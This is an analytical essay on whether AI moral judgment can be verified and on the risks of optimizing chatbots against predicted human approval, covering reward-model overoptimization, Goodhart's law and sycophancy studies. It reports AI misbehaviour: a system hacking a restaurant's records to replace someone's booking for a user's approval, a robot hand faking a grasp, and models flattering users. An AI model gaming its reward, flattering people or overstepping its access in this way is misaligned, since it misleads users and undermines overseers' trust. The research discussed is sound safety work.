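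The result on philosophical arguments is hard to interpret because, if the standard was other people's scores, a model that judged arguments better than people do would have lost marks for disagreeing with them. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, makes this point about value judgments in general. People's moral judgments are fallible, so a machine could in principle make better ones. But asking ordinary users whether it does would rely on the same fallible judgments, and asking people with a reputation for wisdom would assume that they are the right judges. Chess players can trust a program's advice because they know it wins. Prewitt concludes that efforts to measure how good AI is at moral judgment will never tell us anything worth taking seriously.

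That goes too far if there are tests that catch some moral errors. Several candidates exist, and they catch different ones.

### Consistency

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference such as crowdworkers' answers, and 28 tested whether the verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. A consistency test is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular verdict is right, so it comes closer to a verifier than the other candidates do.

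It can catch errors in a predictor that fits its labels perfectly. Snoswell and colleagues warn that combining people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set. For example, three judges may agree that breaking a promise without a good excuse is wrong but disagree about what happened in a particular case.

| Judge | Did she break a promise? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Did she act wrongly? |
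|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers imply both that she acted wrongly and that she did not. A model trained on majority labels would learn this contradiction, and a computer could find it without more verdicts.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In arithmetic, it is often easy to tell. A person who thinks that 8 ÷ ½ is 4 can check by multiplying 4 × ½, get 2 instead of 8, and reject the division because they are surer of the multiplication. Moral judgments can correct each other in the same way if one is much more secure than the other. Otherwise, a model can restore consistency by giving up the better judgment. In DeepMind's self-judging experiment, the model's verdicts became more stable without becoming better.

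### Agreement among independent reasoners

Agreement between reasoners is good evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two proof checkers accepts one in 1,000 faulty proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in a million faulty proofs. If one checker is a copy of the other, both still accept one in 1,000.

Go and chess provide cases of independent agreement between programs and human players. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but it discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings that the researchers examined. This is good evidence that the openings are sound, because the program and the human players found them in different ways.

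Moral reasoners are rarely so independent. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so agreement among ten models may reflect a single opinion. People from distant cultures are more independent, and their disagreement can expose a local prejudice, but they may still share human tendencies such as favouring their own group. A moral reasoner that had never learned from people would be a better check, but without a verifier it would have nothing to learn from.

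### Later endorsement by the people concerned

A hospital could ask patients a year after a decision whether they think it was right. By then they would know how things turned out and have had time to think. This would catch many judgments that rested on haste or ignorance, and give members of ethics committees some of the feedback they usually lack.

Endorsement still relies on human opinion about the answer, so it is not strictly a verifier, though the opinion comes from someone in a better position to judge. It can also leave out the people with the strongest objection. If two patients needed the same kidney and one died waiting, only the recipient is left to endorse or reject the decision. Animals and people not yet born can't answer either.

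A decision can also shape the person who later assesses it. One adult may be grateful that his parents made him practise the piano, and another may be grateful to a sect that raised him to obey its leader. Asking them doesn't reveal whose gratitude is well founded. Prewitt raises a similar worry that if people defer to an AI model's moral predictions, their opinions will move towards those predictions. The model's measured accuracy will then rise even if its judgment has not improved.

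### Measured consequences

Counting deaths does not require anyone's moral opinion. If a vaccine turned out to cause 50 deaths per million children instead of 5, while still preventing only 10, most people who had approved of it would change their minds. Someone who approved of smoking in offices could learn from medical evidence that it made their colleagues ill. Measuring consequences can therefore reveal moral errors that rest on false factual beliefs.

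Measuring consequences can't settle how much each one matters. Two people can agree that a vaccine causes 5 deaths and prevents 10, and still disagree about whether causing the 5 is wrong. Choosing what to measure also involves a moral view. A hospital that measures only the number of lives saved has decided not to count fairness or how long each patient can expect to live. The rules of Go settle what counts as winning before the game begins, whereas many moral disputes are about what should count.

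Consequences are also slow to appear and hard to measure. Researchers can compare death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a particular person had told a friend the truth.

### Expert assessment of reasoning

Snoswell and colleagues doubt that moral questions have a ground truth that evaluators can use, except in extreme cases. They propose that a model's verdicts should be well reasoned and fall within an acceptable range, a standard Lazar also defends elsewhere. They add that a model should treat similar cases alike and that its mistakes should be understandable.

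Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 27 evaluated the quality of moral reasoning. Nearly all of those relied on human assessment, and none tested whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues propose dividing a moral justification into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each one. They also propose collecting many examples of good reasoning under various sensible moral theories, training a model to recognize such reasoning, and using that model to reward other models for reasoning well.

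They call the trained model a verifier, by analogy with models that check solutions in other subjects. It is not a verifier in the stricter sense used here, because it would learn what good reasoning is from examples that people had approved. It could still be valuable, because experts can spot a misread fact, an invalid step or a consideration the model overlooked. But they can't catch a false premise that they all accept, and rubrics such as *MoReBench*'s are designed to give similar marks to good arguments for opposite conclusions.

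Like Lazar's standard, this design works better for a system that serves a divided public than for one that is supposed to discover where the public is wrong.

### Moral progress without a verifier

Many societies that had accepted slavery came to reject it without a verifier. Opponents of slavery combined several of the imperfect tests. They pointed out that many of its defenders also professed that all people were equal before God. They published accounts by people who had been enslaved, such as Olaudah Equiano's autobiography of 1789, so that readers could learn how slavery affected them. They also collected evidence of how many captives died at sea. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 that abolished slavery in most of its empire. Tests that relied on the views of most free people or of respected thinkers would have helped less, since even Aristotle had defended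 slavery.

Mathematics also advanced for more than two thousand years before computers could check proofs. Torres cites a number theorist's remark that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians had checked most of that work by reading one another's proofs. The results that the new proof uses have now passed a computer's checks too, which suggests that reading was fairly reliable, although Claude and Alpöge would have had to avoid any result that turned out to be false.

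So people can make progress without a verifier, and the lack of one doesn't prove that a machine could never judge better than its teachers. But people arguing about ethics often can't settle disagreements the way mathematicians can. When someone points out a gap in a proof, the author can usually see it and accept that the proof fails, however much they wanted it to work. Philosophers who fully understand each other's arguments still disagree about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

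We judge the rejection of slavery to be progress by our present standards, but any society that judges this way will count changes towards its own views as progress, even if its values have merely drifted. People who had come to accept slavery again might regard abolition as a temporary mistake.

This objection is stronger for some changes in moral view than for others. Many arguments against slavery appealed to standards that its defenders already accepted, or refuted false claims, such as the claim that enslaved people were content. Someone who changed their mind for these reasons corrected an error by their own earlier standards, so we don't rely only on our own standards when we call the change a correction. If a change of view comes from a change in basic values, such as caring more about equality and less about honour, it may be wrong by the old standards and right by the new ones.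 In that case, none of the candidate tests can show which side is right.

Even the clearest moral corrections took decades and depended on persuading people one by one, whereas AlphaGo Zero received correct scores for millions of games in three days. A language model can help people correct moral errors by offering arguments and evidence for them to assess. But its developers can't reward it for moral insight the way DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo Zero for winning, because they would first have to know which of its disagreements with people were insights.

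## Optimizing for predicted moral approval

Developers have no way to verify moral insight, but they can train a system to score higher on predicted human approval. They already train chatbots this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. A model that predicts moral verdicts could serve as the reward model for a system that chooses actions.

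A model can predict moral judgments well enough for forecasting and still be a bad optimization target. Someone who uses Delphi to forecast opinion about everyday situations will probably never encounter its approval of genocide that creates jobs. But a planner that rewords its proposals and keeps the higher-scoring wording will tend to find that error and others like it.

### The best of 1,000 options

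Suppose a hospital has 1,000 draft policies for allocating kidneys and adopts the one with the highest predicted approval. The score of each draft is

score = value + error.

Value is how good the policy is, by whatever standard one accepts, and error is how much the predictor overrates it. Suppose the two are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the predictor were used only to forecast the value of each of the 1,000 drafts, it would overrate about as many as it underrated, and its average error would be about zero.

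The hospital looks only at the top. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed numbers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With both averages at zero, it is

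expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

Here the two variances are equal, so about 2.3 of the 4.6 is value and 2.3 is error.

| Drafts searched | Winning score | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The hospital's policy has half the value its score predicted, but it is still far better than a random draft, and a wider search finds a better one. A less accurate predictor gives the winning policy a higher score but selects one with less value. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would be about 7.2, but the policy's actual value would be only 1.4.

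### When extreme errors are more common than extreme values

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, while value is still normally distributed. The t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its heavier tails make extreme errors much more common.

| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
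|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When prediction errors are heavy-tailed, a moderately high score suggests a good draft, but a very high score suggests a large prediction error. The best of 1,000 drafts will usually score above 10, in which case its expected value is 0.4 or less. The best of a million will score around 100 and have an expected value of about 0.04. With still more drafts, the top score continues to rise and the expected value of the top draft approaches that of a random one.

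Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for errors that are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also checked two reward models for heavy tails, partly by scoring 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed. They caution that future reward models may differ and that real errors are probably not independent of value.

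Optimizing a score can have worse results when its error and the true value are dependent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur at the lowest values, so optimizing the score drives value to its minimum. They also show that value keeps rising with optimization when value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more than error, even if the two are correlated.

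*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk about safety work at Google DeepMind, gives an example in which the error is large because the act is bad. A user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs up.

### Mistakes about approval and mistakes in approving

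The predictor may be wrong about what people would approve, and people may be wrong to approve it. The thumbs up for the stolen table is a mistake in approving, and a reward model that predicted it would be predicting correctly. It helps to split the error in two:

score = value + approval error + prediction error.

Approval error is how much people overrate an option, and prediction error is how much the model overrates their approval. Suppose all three parts are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the system again takes the best of 1,000 options.

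| What the score predicts | Winning score | Value | Approval error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, imperfectly | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Approval, perfectly | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Value, perfectly | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting approval perfectly raises the value of the chosen option from 1.9 to 2.3. It also raises the approval error from 1.9 to 2.3, because the search no longer selects for the model's mistakes and so selects more strongly for people's. Better prediction helps, but it can't improve the hospital's result beyond the one in the second row.

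Dragan describes an experiment on a task where the researchers knew what counted as success. Training on human feedback improved the system's ratings from human evaluators but made its actual performance worse. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

A capable model may well represent the difference between what people value and what they rate highly. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards without realizing that anyone cared about it. Today's language models can answer that the owner probably wants it left alone. Dragan now worries that developers don't know how to make that knowledge the training target, so they train on a learned score instead. Asking the model is unreliable because rewording a question can reverse its answer,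 and correcting the ratings for people's mistakes would require a model of human error, which nobody has.

### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization is pushing a learned score so far that it keeps rising while the thing it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured it at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Finally, they optimized a chatbot against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

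They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. They measured how far either method had moved the chatbot from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if its answers are as likely as before and grows as they become less typical. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

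best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The small model's own score went on rising. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

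If the reward model's errors had all been normal and independent, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better, the model learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score.

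These experiments used GPT-3-generation models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

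√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The same pattern held, a little less tightly, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

All of these studies treat the gold model, or another model's preferences, as the truth, so they measure what happens when optimization exploits prediction error. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between people's labels and what people really want as a separate source of overoptimization and the main limitation of their work.

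### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Sharma and co-authors found that both people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, so an accurate model of people's ratings would reward some flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models responded that the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

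They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people each read about a conflict in which the community had blamed the narrator, followed by an AI answer that either supported the narrator or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants then rated themselves, or the narrator, on scales from 1 to 7.

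| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Written scenario | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of having been in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

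Rawls would have excluded these ratings because a person who asks whether they wronged a friend has a stake in the answer. The written scenarios are better evidence of mistaken approval, because an outside group had judged the narrator to be at fault. In the live chats, nobody else had heard the story, and some participants may have been in the right.

The answers also changed what people believed about their own conduct, so the ratings are not a fixed target. A system trained on such ratings can raise its score partly by making users more certain that they deserve the praise.

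### Telling both sides that they are right

A chatbot that sides with a user against Reddit's verdict may only have different moral standards. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, controls for this by presenting each conflict from both sides. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 posts from the other person's point of view, all by users the community had judged not at fault. The test measures how often a model judges both narrators not at fault. DeepMind also used this test in its experiment with self-judged arguments.

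On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

There are two reasons to treat the 48% with care. First, Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Second, leniency alone would produce a high figure. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts without favouring whoever was speaking.

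*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same conduct when replying to the person concerned and when assessing it independently. All seven gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings. When replying to the person, they moved from blaming them to clearing them much more often than the reverse. Leniency towards everyone would not produce that difference. It looks more like Dragan's worry that a model can give a sterner verdict but has learned to say something more welcome.

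In the most public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after complaints that it flattered users. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT work, cites the withdrawal as an example of a problem that developers without the right tests may notice only after release. The version that cleared both narrators in 40% of cases dates from November 2024, so the withdrawn update probably exaggerated an existing tendency. Like chatbots' omission bias, the pattern is hard to see for someone who rates one reply at a time.

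### Where the flattery comes from

ELEPHANT also looked for a cause in the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. In 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also more often vague (58% compared with 54%), but they were no more likely to accept a doubtful premise in the question. The tilt towards validation is small, but training a model to score higher on these preferences could amplify it.

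Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference training explains less of models' sycophancy than most researchers had assumed. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: learning to predict text, learning from example answers, and learning from preferences. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy benchmarks, including ELEPHANT, were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

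In OLMo 3, the ELEPHANT score was 53% after text prediction, 84% after example answers and 88% after preference training. Most of the increase came from the examples, which developers choose. This partly agrees with the finding that chat training probably caused one model family's omission bias.

The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots may get far more preference training. But the result means that sycophancy in a chatbot isn't by itself evidence of overoptimization, because some sycophancy is ordinary imitation of agreeable answers.

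### Countermeasures and their costs

Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour, measured by the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from ordinary behaviour, the chatbot's gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

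The penalty can fail altogether when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer that scores 10,000 by mistake once in a million replies. If training makes it give that answer once in a thousand replies, its average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with about 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases the average score can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

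A penalty for departing from a model's original behaviour also preserves that behaviour's faults. Yang's three models were sycophantic before preference training began, so staying close to their original behaviour would have kept most of the flattery. The penalty for the same departure would be equal whether a system had found a real moral improvement or a loophole.

One way to decide when to stop optimizing is to limit the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that this limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Developers can also collect new ratings as they optimize and stop when these begin to fall. This finds the point where people's approval peaks, but if the raters share a mistake, their ratings may keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

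Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, so an option needs to score well with all or most of them. If developers average four models whose prediction errors are independent, the best of 1,000 options in the example with approval error contains 2.2 of value, up from 1.9, and the prediction error drops from 1.9 to 0.5. The approval error rises to 2.2, because all four models learned from the same people. Training and running four models also costs about four times as much. In practice the models' prediction errors overlap, and Eisenstein and co-authors concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward models.

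As optimization continues, a model's answers stop resembling the reward model's training data. Developers address this by training for a while, collecting human ratings of the new answers, updating the reward model and continuing. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the gold score rises by β d log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It also assumes a gold model whose judgments never change, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer that they were in the right after one conversation.

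Developers can also train directly against a known fault such as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies on ELEPHANT, and many overshot. When they told GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate, it challenged users' premises far more often than people do, but it also validated users' feelings more than before. Rewriting each post in the third person lowered GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides only from 40% to 35%. Further training on preferred answers worked better. The best of four versions, which they trained to favour responsibility, cleared both sides in 23% of cases. All of these remedies need someone to notice the fault first and decide how much agreement is right.

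Another approach is to optimize less hard, by choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. Suppose the hospital picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring drafts. With normal errors and no separate approval error, the expected value is about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top draft, so the hospital gives up nearly half of the benefit. Now suppose that one draft is a disaster with a value of −100 and that a blind spot gives it the highest score. The hospital would be certain to adopt it if it took the top draft, but would adopt it only 1% of the time if it picked at random, and the expected value of picking at random would still be about 0.2.

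The threshold has to stay moderate. Kwa and colleagues show that accepting any option above a threshold also fails with heavy-tailed errors if the threshold is high enough, because almost every option that passes does so through an error in its rating. Choosing at random among the highly rated options does little about an error that most of them share. If most of the highest-rated replies to a user's account of a quarrel say the user did nothing wrong, a random pick usually will too.
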